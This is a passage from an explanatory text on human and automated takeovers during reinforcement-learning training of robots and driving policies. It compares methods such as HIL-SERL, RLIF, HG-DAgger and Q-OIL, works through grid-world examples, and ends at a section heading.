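difference in states visited ≤ β × γ / (1 − γ) × average difference between the two policies

Both differences range from 0 to 2. If the policies differ by 0.5 on average and β is 0.01, the limit is about 0.5. If β is 0.05, the limit is about 2.5, which is uninformative because the difference can't exceed 2 anyway. The learner is therefore better prepared to drive alone if the teacher rarely takes over, and TS2C penalizes the learner for the step before each takeover.

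### Results with good and bad teachers

In practice, the designer doesn't know the teacher's values, so TS2C estimates them. It first lets the teacher drive for 50,000 steps with some random noise, then trains ten neural networks on the results. During the learner's training, the teacher takes over if the average estimated loss is above 1.2, or if the ten networks disagree too much about the learner's choice, which suggests an unfamiliar situation. The researchers chose these thresholds to keep takeovers below 5% of steps. With this loss threshold and a discount of 0.99, the theorem allows a shortfall of well over 100, so the measured results matter more than the guarantee.

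Xue and colleagues trained learners in MetaDrive on 100 road scenes and tested them on 50 others. They took three teachers, one good, one average and one poor, from different stages of a single training run. TS2C's learners reached a similar level with all three within 200,000 steps, and did better than the weaker teachers. Learners trained with EGPO or importance advising did much worse when the teacher was average or poor. TS2C's learners also crashed and left the lane less often during training than learners trained with either of the other methods.

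EGPO and TS2C differ in more than the takeover rule, so the researchers also tested TS2C with the action rule from EGPO, under which the teacher intervenes whenever the learner acts differently than the teacher would. The learners then did badly, which suggests that the rule accounts for much of the difference in results. The frequency of takeovers also supports this, since it dropped quickly under TS2C but stayed high under EGPO.

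How well the action rule works also depends on how varied the teacher's behaviour is. EGPO did very poorly with a teacher that nearly always chose the same action in a given situation, because that teacher's policy gave almost any other action a very low probability. But EGPO did best in one of three simulated control tasks, balancing a pendulum. Each action in that task is a single number, and Xue and colleagues suggest that the teacher's choice was already close to the best one. In the other two tasks, hopping and walking, EGPO struggled, and TS2C beat a standard learner without a teacher.

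These results show that a poor driver can be a useful teacher, but they don't contradict the warning about unsafe teachers. A teacher that takes over on fewer than 5% of steps leaves most of the driving to the learner. The learner also trains on data from the teacher's 50,000 warm-up steps, which may explain some of its advantage over learners without a teacher. The noise during the warm-up also makes the teacher drive less carefully than usual.

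### Takeovers on real roads and robot arms

More recent work has tried takeovers on physical machines. In *From Learning to Mastery*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy in a real vehicle on Tianjin University's campus roads, among pedestrians, cyclists and other cars. A person could take control at any time with a button, the steering wheel or the pedals. Training lasted 100,000 steps, which they put at about two hours, though at their rate of ten steps per second it would take nearly three.

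The person took over often during the first 10,000 steps, when the vehicle moved almost at random, and less often over the next 30,000. Takeovers rose sharply again around 50,000 steps, when the researchers introduced more complicated traffic. By 80,000 steps, the vehicle could complete the route without help. The results for the real vehicle include how often the person took over, but not how many dangerous moments there were.

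Li and colleagues did count collisions and other dangerous events in MetaDrive, where the same method had about 32 over 50,000 training steps. The best standard learner without a teacher had about 7,440 over a million steps, an average of about 370 per 50,000 steps, or nearly 12 times as many. A person who drove all 50,000 steps had 23. Training with a person ready to take over was therefore a little more dangerous than that person's own driving, but the person had to drive for only about 30% of the steps.

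In 2026, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance*, based takeovers on a direct measure of danger, the gap to nearby vehicles in seconds:

cost = 1 − distance / (safe gap in seconds × speed), or 0 if this is negative

In one driving method, the teacher takes over when a cost based on the gap to the car ahead passes a threshold. At 20 metres per second, a safe gap of two seconds is 40 metres, so a car 30 metres ahead gives a cost of 1 − 30/40 = 0.25. The threshold changes with the learner's recent safety, so a learner that has been driving safely gets more freedom. The teacher had trained on a simpler highway, rewarded only for moving, so it did not need to know the learner's task. In lane-changing experiments, the method reduced the crash ratio by 75% and raised the average speed by 6.9% compared with a learner that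 had a safety constraint but no teacher. This comparison doesn't show how much the adjustable threshold contributed, because it didn't include a teacher with a fixed threshold.

*UniIntervene++* replaces fixed thresholds with values that the system learns during training. A scheduler chooses among three ways of controlling a real robot arm:

- The learner's current policy can act.
- A correction program can steer the arm back to a point on a successful demonstration.
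- A scripted program can plan movements and gripper actions from the estimated positions of the objects.

The scheduler picks the option with the highest learned value in the current situation and incurs a small penalty for using either program. It could still come to rely on the programs and fail to detect that the learner had improved, so the system sets aside periods in which the learner acts without help. The learner passes if it makes enough progress along the demonstrated path without straying too far from it. The periods get longer after several passes and shorter after a dangerous deviation.

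Across five tasks, including plugging in a USB connector and folding a towel, policies trained with *UniIntervene++* succeeded in 89.67% of attempts, compared with 83.67% for HIL-SERL, an earlier system in which a person decides when to take over. People controlled the arm for only 0.77% of training steps under *UniIntervene++*, compared with 54.03% under HIL-SERL. Programs also took control under *UniIntervene++*, and together with people they controlled 56.04% of the steps. In a ring-moving task, the learner's share of control grew from 36% to 91% as its success rate rose from zero to 88%.

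Most of the improvement seems to have come from the scripted program. Without it, learners failed completely on both tasks in this test. When the scheduler chose at random with fixed probabilities, success fell only from 88% to 75% on the ring task and from 85% to 80% on towel folding. The script mattered because it could retry a failed grasp. When the gripper closed without catching the ring, the script opened it and tried again, while AutoSERL, a simpler automatic system, guided the arm back to the demonstrated path and let it carry on empty.

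The remaining human takeovers under *UniIntervene++* came mostly early in training, when the untrained policy could move the arm into unsafe states.

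## What the learner takes from an intervention

After a takeover, the designer has to decide what the learner should store. The learner proposed one action, the teacher carried out another, and a reward followed. If the designer chooses badly, the learner can learn to seek out danger, because a rescue always follows.

### When rescue is free

Suppose the robot stands on the square above the fifth edge square, and the teacher rescues it from falls by carrying it to the charging station. Without help, the robot needs seven moves to reach the station, so at a discount of 0.9 the best route is worth 10 × 0.9⁶, or about 5.3. The robot instead moves down onto the edge square and tries to move down again, and the teacher catches it and carries it to the station, where it receives a reward of 10.

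If the learner credits that reward to the move it proposed, repeated updates bring the value of "down" on the edge square to 10. The value of "down" on the square above then approaches 0.9 × 10 = 9. Since 9 is more than 5.3, the robot learns to head for the edge and try to drive off it. Without the teacher, the same two moves are worth 0.9 × −100 = −90.

If the learner receives a penalty of 20 for every takeover, "down" on the edge square is worth 10 − 20 = −10, so the best move there is "right", at about 5.9. Moving down to the edge is worth 5.3 again, and the robot gains nothing from being rescued. A penalty of 3 would be too small, because the rescue would still be worth 7, more than the 5.9 for "right". The penalty has to be larger than the advantage of being rescued, about 4.1 here, which a designer seldom knows in advance.

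Crediting the reward to the teacher's action, as in the basic loop at the start, prevents the worst of this, because "down" on the edge square then gains nothing from the rescue. But the squares leading to the edge still gain value from what a skilled teacher did next, which the learner may not be able to do itself.

### Replaying corrections as ordinary experience

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system that stores the teacher's actions as if they were the learner's own. A person watches a robot arm and can take over with a 3D mouse. The arm earns a reward of 1 when an image classifier labels the task complete, and 0 otherwise.

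The system keeps two stores of experience. One starts with 20 to 30 human demonstrations, and the other collects everything that happens during training. The learner's own steps go only into the second store, while the person's corrections go into both. Each training batch takes half its examples from each store, so the learner revisits corrections more often than its own steps.

For example, suppose the first store holds 5,000 steps, including 3,000 corrections, and the second holds 30,000, including the same 3,000. The chance of drawing a given correction is proportional to 1/5,000 + 1/30,000, while the chance of drawing a given step of the learner's own is proportional to 1/30,000. The learner therefore trains on each correction seven times as often as on each of its own steps.

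The update is much like the one in Q-learning, except that it uses the average value of the learner's likely next actions instead of the value of the best one. The teacher doesn't have to be excellent, because the reward determines how much each correction is worth. However, Luo and colleagues warn against repeatedly making long interventions that end in success, because the learner then overestimates its values and training can become unstable, a milder form of the free-rescue problem. They found that the policy improved faster when the person made specific corrections and otherwise let the robot explore.

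HIL-SERL trained policies for 12 tasks, including inserting a memory card, fitting a timing belt with two arms and flipping an object in a pan. The policies succeeded every time on all 12. Policies that only imitated people, using a similar amount of human data, succeeded 49.7% of the time on average. HIL-SERL's policies were also faster, taking 5.4 seconds per attempt compared with 9.6. Training took between 1 and 2.5 hours for every task except the timing belt, which took 6.

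Human corrections were impractical in one of the 12 tasks, whipping a block out of a Jenga tower, so the learner had only demonstrations and its own attempts to learn from. The perfect scores may not carry over to other settings, since HIL-SERL fell well short of them in the tests of *UniIntervene++* described earlier. Success rates also don't measure how much damage the person prevented. In tasks involving contact, a separate low-level controller limited the arm's movements for safety whether or not anyone stepped in.

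### Copying the correction, or avoiding the takeover

A learner can also simply copy the correction. In a method called DAgger, the learner acts and an expert later labels each state it reached with the right action. In HG-DAgger, a person takes over instead, and the learner stores the states and the person's actions. Training then minimizes

loss = −log π_s(teacher's action | state)

The loss is 2.3 when the learner gives the teacher's action a probability of 0.1, and falls to 0.22 when that probability rises to 0.8. The loss doesn't depend on reward, so a rescue can't inflate any values. Corrections also cover the states that the learner's own mistakes lead to. In theory, the worst-case error then grows in proportion to the length of the task, while for a learner that copies only recorded demonstrations it grows with the square of the length.

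A learner that imitates the teacher's corrections copies bad ones as closely as good ones. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A learner that copies this learns to brake at the last moment rather than to avoid getting so close.

RLIF (reinforcement learning via intervention feedback) uses the timing of a correction and ignores its quality. The learner receives −1 for the step that led the teacher to take over and 0 for every other step, with no reward for the task itself. If the two steps before the penalized one lead unavoidably to it, a discount factor of 0.9 makes the nearer step worth −0.9 and the earlier one −0.81. The penalty spreads back in this way to the earlier moves that led to the takeover.

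RLIF assumes that the teacher is more likely to step in after a bad action. The teacher doesn't have to be able to do the task, as long as it can recognize when the learner is doing it badly. Luo and colleagues tested this with simulated teachers that chose their own actions with one policy and judged the learner with separate values, which could be much better than the policy. When a teacher judged the difference between its action and the learner's to be large enough, it stepped in with a high probability, such as 95%. In the table, 100 is the score of a reference expert.

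| Task | Teacher's own score | RLIF, takeovers based on judgment | RLIF, takeovers at random | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen with a robot hand | About 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Walking | About 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| Hopping | About 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

Most of the difference came from the timing of the takeovers. When the researchers made the teacher's judgment less accurate, the learners did worse. RLIF had a smaller advantage with good teachers. With a teacher that scored about 110 at walking, RLIF scored 109, and a version of HG-DAgger with random takeovers scored 113.

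A theorem in the same paper separates the teacher's two abilities. For RLIF, the difference between the best possible return and the learner's is at most

smaller of (judge's shortfall, actor's shortfall) + δ × ε / (1 − γ)

For imitation, the limit on the learner's shortfall is the actor's shortfall plus the same last term. The judge's shortfall is the gap between the best possible return and the return of the policy behind the teacher's judgment. The actor's shortfall is the same gap for the policy behind the teacher's corrections. δ is how much worse the learner's action must be before the teacher steps in, and ε is how often the learner chooses differently from the teacher. Suppose the best possible return is 100, the policy behind the corrections would get 20, and the policy behind the judgment would get 90. With δ at 1, ε at 0.1 and γ at 0.99, the last term is 10. The learner's shortfall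 is then at most 20 under RLIF and 90 under imitation.

A robot arm supervised by real people learned in about 20 minutes to fit a peg into a hole with 1.5 millimetres of tolerance, and it succeeded every time. It also learned to unfold a cloth, with 95% success.

A learner trained this way learns only to avoid interventions. If the teacher interrupted only for danger, a robot that circled in a corner of the floor would score 0, the highest possible score, so the teacher also has to step in when the robot makes no progress.

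### Marking both actions

A takeover also provides a comparison, since the teacher chose one action and rejected another. Proxy value propagation, a method from 2023, gives the human action a high value and the overridden action a low one. With values of 1 and −1, for example, if a driver steers left when the learner would have gone straight, "left" gets 1 and "straight" gets −1. The method needs no task reward, but it assumes that the person was right. *ReF-HIL* (2026) applies a related idea to a real robot arm, shaping the learned values around each human action.

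The comparison covers only the state where the person stepped in, and the states just ahead may be more dangerous. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, extend it to states that the learner would probably have reached. In their driving experiments, the method worked as follows:

1. Once a second, or every ten steps, the learner proposes an action, and a program predicts the car's path if it keeps repeating that action.
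2. The person sees the path on the screen and decides whether to take over for the next second.
3. At each step of a takeover, the learner stores the person's action as one to copy.
4. It also stores a preference for the person's action over its own, both in the current state and in the next four states on its predicted path.

The learner trains on both kinds of record at once. For the preferences, it minimizes

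loss = −log σ(0.1 × (log π_s(person's action) − log π_s(own action)))

where σ is the S-shaped function used earlier in comparing a language model's good and bad attempts. If the learner gives the person's action a probability of 0.1 and its own 0.6, the loss is 0.79. If training reverses those probabilities, the loss falls to 0.61.

The method assumes that the same correction would still be right a few steps later, which becomes less likely the further ahead it is applied. Steering 10 degrees left may avoid an obstacle 20 metres away but not one 5 metres away. If the correction is applied too few steps ahead, the learner gets no information about the most dangerous states. Cai and colleagues proved an upper bound on the learner's shortfall that includes both errors, and found that four steps worked best in MetaDrive.

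Five students with driving licences took part in the study. After 10,000 training steps, the results with human teachers were:

| Method | Steps driven by the person | Success without help |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive preferences | 2,900 | 76% |
| Proxy value propagation | 4,900 | 46% |
| Thrifty-DAgger, in which the learner asks for help | 3,200 | 45% |
| Copying 20,000 steps of human driving | 20,000 | 0% |

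The people themselves succeeded in 95% of drives. Training with the new method took 12 minutes.

To test which parts of the method mattered, the researchers used a trained driving policy as the teacher instead of people. The full method reached 81%, compared with 42% without the preferences and 4% without the copying. Copying the teacher's action in the predicted states, without comparing it with the rejected action, gave only 36%. The learner therefore needed training on which action to avoid as well as which to take.

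The prediction could be fairly crude. A simple model of the car's motion that assumed all other traffic stood still gave 78%. But all the experiments were in simulation, and the method assumes that the person always knows and carries out the best correction. It would therefore copy a late, panicked swerve to four more states.

These methods record the same takeover differently. Suppose the robot has just moved down into the row above the edge row. It proposes "down" again, and the teacher moves it right instead.

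| Method | The rejected "down" | The teacher's "right" | The robot's previous move |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | Not stored | Stored twice, reward 0 | Stored once, reward 0 |
| HG-DAgger | Not stored | An action to copy | Not stored |
| RLIF | Not stored | Stored, reward 0 | Stored, reward −1 |
| Proxy value propagation | Low value | High value | No label |
| Predictive preferences, looking one step ahead | Worse than "right" here and on the edge square below | An action to copy, and better than "down" on both squares | Not stored |

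Only RLIF directly penalizes the robot for approaching the edge, and only predictive preferences discourage it from entering the edge square, where it never went.

### Keeping advice for later

The learner can also reuse a teacher's answers instead of asking again. Sahir, Das and colleagues (2022), in *Methodical Advice Collection and Reuse in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, train a separate network to predict what the teacher would advise. While the advice budget lasts, the learner asks the teacher in the states where it is most uncertain. Once the budget runs out, it follows the network's predictions instead, provided the network's uncertainty is low. The learner uses these predictions in half of its episodes at first and in a tenth later.

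In Pong, learners that reused advice finished with an average score of 12.3, about the same as their teacher. Learners that asked in the same way but did not reuse the answers scored 9.4, and those without advice scored 6.1. In Q*bert, learners that reused advice finished with 3,654 points, compared with 2,679 for those without advice. During the middle third of training, however, they averaged only 660 points, compared with 1,709 without advice. Learners that asked without reusing the answers fell just as far behind, so the advice itself probably caused the delay. Across five games, the new method was not significantly better than an earlier one by Ilhan and colleagues, which used only the uncertainty of the imitation network.

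Another approach is to store each piece of advice and look it up in similar states. An earlier system sorted states into clusters and stored one action per cluster. In one robot task, it sorted images made of 12,288 numbers into just four clusters, so very different situations could share the same advice. *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding* replaces the clusters with a learned measure of similarity:

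1. Before training, a teacher acts alone, and a network learns to predict its actions from the last 16 states.
2. The designer removes the network's final part. The rest of the network turns any sequence of 16 states into a short list of numbers, which tends to be similar when the teacher would act similarly.
3. When the learner receives advice, it stores the action with the current list.
4. When there is no new advice, the learner finds up to five stored lists that are similar enough to the current one. It takes a majority vote of their actions, or averages them if actions are numbers.
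5. If the stored actions agree well enough, the learner follows the result with a probability that starts at 80% and gradually falls.

Similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists. The lists (1, 2) and (2, 4) point in the same direction and score 1, while (1, 2) and (2, 1) score 0.8, which is below every threshold in the main experiments.

In a task where a simulated four-legged robot learned to walk, a system that could reuse advice only in exactly the same state never reused any. The new method reused advice about 120,000 times. The new method also learned faster at first in all four tasks. Part of that advantage may be because the network had already trained on the teacher's actions.

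Stored advice can hurt the learner's performance later in training. With a lower similarity threshold, the walking robot reused more advice and did better early on, but its performance then did not stabilize. Advice that helps a beginner may be worse than what the learner has since learned to do, and the memory has no mechanism for comparing the two.

Wrong advice also does more harm when the learner stores it. If the learner uses a wrong answer only once, the harm tends to fade, but a stored one can override the learner's improved judgment many times. The walking robot's learning suffered when its adviser was wrong 10% of the time, and the method had no way to correct the advice. A majority vote offers some protection. With two possible actions and five stored answers, each with an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the vote is wrong only about 0.9% of the time. But the walking robot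 averages its stored actions, so a single wrong one can shift the result.

Advice that is correct in one place can be dangerous when the learner reuses it in another. On the upper rows of the robot's floor, "down" is often good advice, since the station is at the bottom. If an edge square seems similar enough to those squares, the memory supplies five votes for "down" and the robot falls. None of these experiments counted damage during training, so they don't show how often this would happen.

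### When the teacher leaves

A learner trained with takeovers may meet new states once it is alone. Xue and colleagues' theorem limits this difference between training and acting alone. Suppose the teacher turns the robot back whenever it is about to enter the bottom row. The robot never learns what to do there, and once it is alone, one random move can put it on an edge square for the first time.

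Designers can reduce the problem by withdrawing the teacher gradually. In HIL-SERL, the person simply steps in less often as the policy improves. Huang and colleagues automate the process through the adjustable cost threshold in their lane-changing method. Once the teacher takes over, it drives for the rest of the episode. After every 4,000 steps, the method updates the threshold:

new threshold = old threshold + 0.5 × (reference rate − recent takeover rate)

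The takeover rate is the share of steps that the teacher controls. A reference rate of 5% gave the best results. Suppose the threshold is 0.2, so the teacher takes over when the gap falls below 80% of the safe distance. If the teacher has been driving 25% of the time, the threshold drops to 0.2 + 0.5 × (0.05 − 0.25) = 0.1, and the teacher takes over sooner. If it has been driving 1% of the time, the threshold rises to 0.22.

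Under this rule, a higher threshold leads to fewer takeovers, which raises the threshold again until it reaches a fixed maximum, so the rule doesn't hold the takeover rate at 5%. A low takeover rate may therefore mean that the learner has become safer or only that the threshold has risen.

The method also reduces the teacher's influence in other ways. It penalizes the learner for actions that the teacher would rarely take, but the penalty shrinks as the learner meets its safety limit. As takeovers become rarer, each training batch contains fewer of the teacher's steps. The method also gives less weight to teacher actions that the learner would rarely choose. If the teacher gives an action a probability of 0.8 and the learner gives it 0.2, that step counts for a quarter as much.

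A separate test compared the adjustable threshold with a fixed takeover setting. In medium traffic, the results after training were:

| Driver | Average reward | Crash ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher alone | 30.37 | 1% |
| Learner before training | 16.29 | 75% |
| Learner trained with the full method | 47.34 | 1% |
| Learner trained with a fixed takeover setting | 46.99 | 6% |
| Learner trained with fixed takeovers, no penalty and no weighting | 37.30 | 39% |

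The fixed setting barely reduced the reward, but the learner crashed six times as often. The risk of relying on takeovers alone is clearer in the last row, where a teacher that almost never crashed produced a learner that crashed in more than a third of its test drives.

The researchers also tested the fully trained learner among cars that followed recorded paths from US Highway 101. Its crash ratio rose to 9%, from 1% or 2% in simulated traffic, but it still crashed less often than any other learner in that test. Part of the increase may be because the recorded cars couldn't brake to avoid the learner.

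## People as teachers, expert and not

The lane-changing teacher was a program, so its designers could set exactly when it took over. A human teacher decides case by case, and how well that works depends on three distinct skills, all covered by the word "expert". *Task skill* is the ability to do the task well. *Danger recognition* is noticing trouble early enough to prevent it. *Teaching skill* is knowing what the learner will learn from an intervention.

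Suppose a robot is learning to reach its charging station without rolling over an edge. A visitor who has never seen the station can still grab the robot before it falls. The engineer who planned the best route knows the task better, but can't prevent a fall without watching the robot. Either of them might carry the robot to the station after each rescue, which would teach it that heading for the edge gets it to the station. Avoiding that mistake takes teaching skill, which people don't acquire by doing the task well.

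The methods described so far need these skills in different amounts. HG-DAgger needs a teacher with task skill, while RLIF and the Atari experiments of Saunders and colleagues mainly need one who can recognize trouble. A non-expert usually lacks task skill, but this may matter little for preventing damage when the danger is obvious. Anyone can see that a learner is near a drop, but it may take years of fitting windows to notice that a panel is about to jam in its frame.

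### Interfaces that ask less of the teacher

Some older systems made teaching require less skill by changing how the person communicated with the learner. In Thomaz and Breazeal's work (2006, 2008), a person could score each step and also send messages suggesting what to do. According to García and Fernández, the interface showed people their score so they could adjust it before sending it. The learner waited 1.5 seconds for messages at the start of each step. If any arrived, it chose at random among the actions they suggested. Otherwise it chose among the actions with the highest Q-values.

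The pause gives a slow person time to advise before the learner acts. It adds 25 minutes to every 1,000 steps, and it only works if the task itself can stop while the person types, which is possible for a wheeled robot beside a drop but not for a helicopter in the air.

Vidal and colleagues (2013) gave the teacher a joystick with two buttons. One button punished the robot and handed control to the teacher, who moved the robot to a better position. The other let the robot continue learning. The teacher didn't have to choose a number or know what a Q-value was. Judah and colleagues (2010) let the teacher scroll through a recording and mark actions as good or bad. This removes the time pressure, but the feedback comes too late to prevent any damage.

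In keepaway, Maclin and colleagues first advised the learner that holding the ball had a high value in certain states. Later, they advised only that holding was better than passing, which García and Fernández consider a more natural way for people to give advice. A football player can make that comparison without knowing the scale of the learner's values.

These changes mostly reduce the need for teaching skill. Apart from the pause, they do little for a person who notices danger too late.

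### Whether people are consistent

García and Fernández argue that risk should be detected automatically rather than by people. The same teacher may step in once but do nothing in a very similar situation later, and may also change their mind about what is risky while the learner is still training.

The two kinds of inconsistency affect a learner differently. Suppose a robot receives −1 whenever a person stops it near the edge, and the person stops it on a random six out of ten approaches. The average penalty is −0.6, which still discourages the robot from going there. Suppose instead that the person intervenes every time at first, but later comes to trust the robot and no longer intervenes. With a learning rate of 0.5 and no other rewards, the learned value goes from −1 to −0.5, −0.25 and −0.125 over three unpunished approaches. The robot unlearns the penalty even though the edge is as dangerous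 as before.

However, people may look inconsistent only because researchers judge them one state at a time. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people, all familiar with operating robots remotely, as each supervised a simulated robot arm on three manipulation tasks. While the arm trained with HIL-SERL, they watched it from two camera angles and took over with a 3D mouse. The 24 runs produced about 200,000 steps, and people controlled the arm for about 40,000 of them.

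The researchers trained a reference policy for each task and used its values to judge the takeovers. The only reward was for success, so a state's value depended on its distance from the goal.

People tended to take over when the robot had stopped making progress, meaning that the value had levelled off or dropped over the last several steps. They do not seem to have been reacting to single bad actions, because the robot's actions just before takeovers were about as good, relative to the best available action, as its actions at other times.

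Two visits to the same state can therefore lead to different reactions if the robot was advancing on one visit and had been stuck on the other. Some of the inconsistency that García and Fernández describe may be of this kind, though probably not all of it. The researchers fitted a rule in which a takeover becomes more likely when the value has fallen by more than 0.158 over nine steps. A fall from 0.60 to 0.40 counts, and one from 0.60 to 0.55 doesn't. They then tried to predict takeovers in data they had not used for fitting:

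| Rule | Share of predicted takeovers that happened | Share of actual takeovers that the rule predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Poor recent progress | 17.5% | 60.6% |
| A single bad action | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Random, at the rate people took over | 8.4% | 8.4% |

Progress was the best predictor of takeovers, but more than four in five of the takeovers it predicted never happened. The researchers had also taught participants to take over when the robot seemed to be failing or making too little progress, so the finding may partly reflect that instruction.

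The finding also affects how much to trust experiments with simulated teachers, since in many of these, including RLIF's, the teacher steps in because of the quality of a single action. Teegavarapu and colleagues ranked six learning methods by their final success with four real people as supervisors, then again with simulated ones. Simulated supervisors following the progress rule produced the same ranking as the real people, while those following the bad-action rule produced a different one that favoured HG-DAgger. With real people, RLIF failed to learn the two tasks within the steps allowed. The test was small, but it is a reason to be cautious about RLIF's high scores with simulated teachers.

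None of the tasks was dangerous, and a person who waits for progress to stall before stepping in could fail to protect a robot near a drop. On the robot's floor, the square above the fifth edge square is worth about 5.3 and the edge square itself about 5.9, because the edge is on the shortest route. By this measure, a robot that drives down to the edge is making progress until the move that destroys it. People might well watch for other signs if a mistake could wreck the robot, but an experiment in which the worst outcome is a dropped object can't show whether they would.

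### How good the corrections were

People also corrected the robot less skilfully than many methods assume. An action taken during a correction left the arm, on average, 3.16 times as many steps from the goal as the best action would have. For full demonstrations, the average was 1.91 times. People may do worse when correcting because they have to start from whatever awkward position the robot has reached.

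Takeovers often achieved little. In 83% of them, the arm moved towards the goal more slowly than the reference policy would have moved it, and in about 30% it ended up further from the goal than when the person stepped in. When the researchers compared each individual corrective action with the one the robot would otherwise have taken, the person's action was better in 51.8% to 69.9% of cases, depending on the participant.

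A low score doesn't always mean the person was wrong. An arm can pick up many objects from the left or the right. If the learner is heading for one side and the person prefers the other, the correction may be a sensible step in a different plan. The learner's final policies and the people both succeeded in roughly 70% to 80% of attempts, although they often chose different actions in the same state. Copying the person in such cases can leave the learner partway between two plans that each work on their own.

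### A bonus for corrections

These findings led Teegavarapu and colleagues to a method, also called Q-OIL, that treats a correction as a suggestion to try, not as the right answer. Whenever a person takes over, the learner adds a small bonus to the reward for each of the person's actions. It then favours those actions for a while and learns from the task's own reward whether they help.

A careless version of this would bring back the problem of free rescue. If corrections earn a bonus, then so does getting into trouble, because trouble leads to corrections. Q-OIL avoids this by keeping two sets of values. The *task values* use only the task's reward. The *optimistic values*, which the learner uses to improve its policy, are

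optimistic value = reward + bonus + discount × task value of what comes next

The bonus therefore counts for the corrected action itself, but the learner never passes it back to the moves that came before.

Suppose the robot can make a good move to a state worth 0.5, or a bad move to a state where a person takes over. The person's correction then leads to a state worth 0.4. The discount is 0.9 and the bonus is 0.5, far larger than the 0.025 in most of the experiments.

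| Action | With one set of values | With two sets of values |
|---|---|---|
| The person's correction | 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.86 | Optimistic 0.86, task 0.36 |
| The bad move that led to it | 0.9 × 0.86 = 0.77 | 0.9 × 0.36 = 0.32 |
| The good move | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 | 0.45 |

With one set of values, the robot learns to prefer the bad move, whereas with two it prefers the good move and still has an extra reason to try the correction if it gets into trouble anyway. In a test on a 20-by-20 grid, a learner with one set spread the bonus to every square it had visited and got stuck, while a learner with two sets reached the goal. On the simulated arm, success with two sets held steady for bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, but with one set it fell as the bonus grew.

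The bonus matters less as people step in less often, because corrections then make up a smaller share of the learner's experience. The learner also copies the corrections, but with a weight of only 0.1.

With the four real supervisors, Q-OIL succeeded more often than the other methods and needed fewer interventions. HIL-SERL failed to learn within the 8,000 to 12,000 steps allowed, although it had achieved perfect scores in its own tests after longer training. On a real robot arm, with one person supervising, Q-OIL learned to put a pen in a bowl, undo a shirt button and insert a peg. Its success rates were 10% to 50% higher than those of the other methods, with almost 30% less human effort.

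The most informative comparison used a two-armed robot that already had a trained policy. The rival method was the same as Q-OIL with the bonus set to zero:

| Task | Success without bonus | Success with bonus | Steps under human control, without bonus | Steps under human control, with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a bottle in a backpack pocket | 0% | 50% | 25.2% | 18.1% |
| Pouring coffee beans from a test tube | 30% | 70% | 23.8% | 10.7% |

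The coffee results come from only ten test attempts each, so the exact gap is uncertain.

The researchers also varied task skill directly, using simulated teachers of different quality. Most methods did well when the teacher always succeeded, including those that copied it. Q-OIL had its largest lead when teachers succeeded about half the time, so a designer who can't find a highly skilled teacher has more reason to use a method like it. But these results only measure task success, and a method that encourages a learner to try a person's mediocre actions could be harmful in tasks where such actions cause damage.

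### Takeovers that come too late

A person who is skilled at the task can still step in late. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, found that delays occurred naturally when human experts supervised a simulated car. Sometimes the expert failed to react, and sometimes the expert saw a mistake developing but waited to see whether the car would recover. Some takeovers came too late for anyone to prevent the crash.

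A learner that copies late takeovers, such as the safety driver's last-moment braking, also learns to react late. Zhu and colleagues measured this effect with a simulated walking figure and a simulated expert whose delay they could control. With equal amounts of training data, HG-DAgger learners trained on long delays ended their test runs early about three times as often as those trained on short ones.

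Their remedy is to ask people how late they were. After a takeover, the person gives it a rating:

1. The car had made a minor mistake.
2. The car had made a serious mistake, such as one that would cause a crash within ten steps.
3. The car was about to crash unless someone acted immediately.
4. The car had already crashed, or the person could not prevent it.

People can give these ratings after the session, so rating doesn't distract them from watching. The ratings show how much error the person tolerated before acting. Suppose one stretch of driving led to a takeover rated 2, and in another stretch a person with a tolerance of 1 didn't step in. The first stretch must contain more error than the second. If the second person's tolerance had been 3, we couldn't tell which stretch had more error, because that person might have let a serious mistake pass.

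A network learns from many such comparisons to score how bad each action is, much as a reward model learns from human preferences. The driving policy then learns to copy the expert where expert data exist and to choose actions with low scores everywhere. It can therefore learn to avoid the early mistakes that lead to a takeover, even without a demonstration of how to avoid them.

On a simulated four-lane highway, 34% of test drives with this method ended early, mostly because the car crashed or left the road, compared with 85% for HG-DAgger. The figures were 24% and 36% on a roundabout, and 40% and 45% at an intersection. When the researchers replaced the ratings with the level of tolerance they had asked the expert to aim for, the highway figure rose from 34% to 58%. An older method assumed that states well before a takeover were good, so it learned to treat the beginnings of mistakes as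 safe, and it failed in every highway drive.

This was imitation learning, with no reward from the task. The crash rates are for the trained policy, not for the period when the experts were supervising. The study shows that the drift García and Fernández warned about can be useful information if people can report it. As the policy improved, Zhu and colleagues asked the experts to tolerate more error, to imitate how people relax as they come to trust a machine.

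Drivers on public roads also make the opposite mistake, taking over when the car's plan is fine. In *Improving While Deployed*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) collected 11,162 takeovers by drivers and safety testers in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. The researchers moved each recorded correction earlier by between half a second and 2.5 seconds, rather than asking people how late they had been. A shifted correction can be wrong for the car's earlier position, and some of the shifted paths ran off the road.

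A second network therefore ranked the shifted corrections alongside the driving model's own plans and random variations of them. If the takeover had been unnecessary, one of the model's own plans could rank first. The training target changed only in the six seconds before a takeover, and only when the top-ranked option scored clearly higher than what the car had done. This replaced about a third of the targets in that period.

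The researchers tested the retrained model in 587 difficult traffic scenes they had reconstructed from real recordings. The original model passed 70.9% of them, a model that copied the recorded drives passed 75.3%, and the retrained model passed 81.6%. Copying made the model slightly worse when another car cut in and when it had to pass an obstacle against oncoming traffic, while the new method improved its performance in both situations. Ren and colleagues trained the model after the drives, so their method couldn't make a late takeover on the road happen sooner. In the tests, the other vehicles followed their recorded paths and couldn't react to the car.

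### A skilled operator fitting windows

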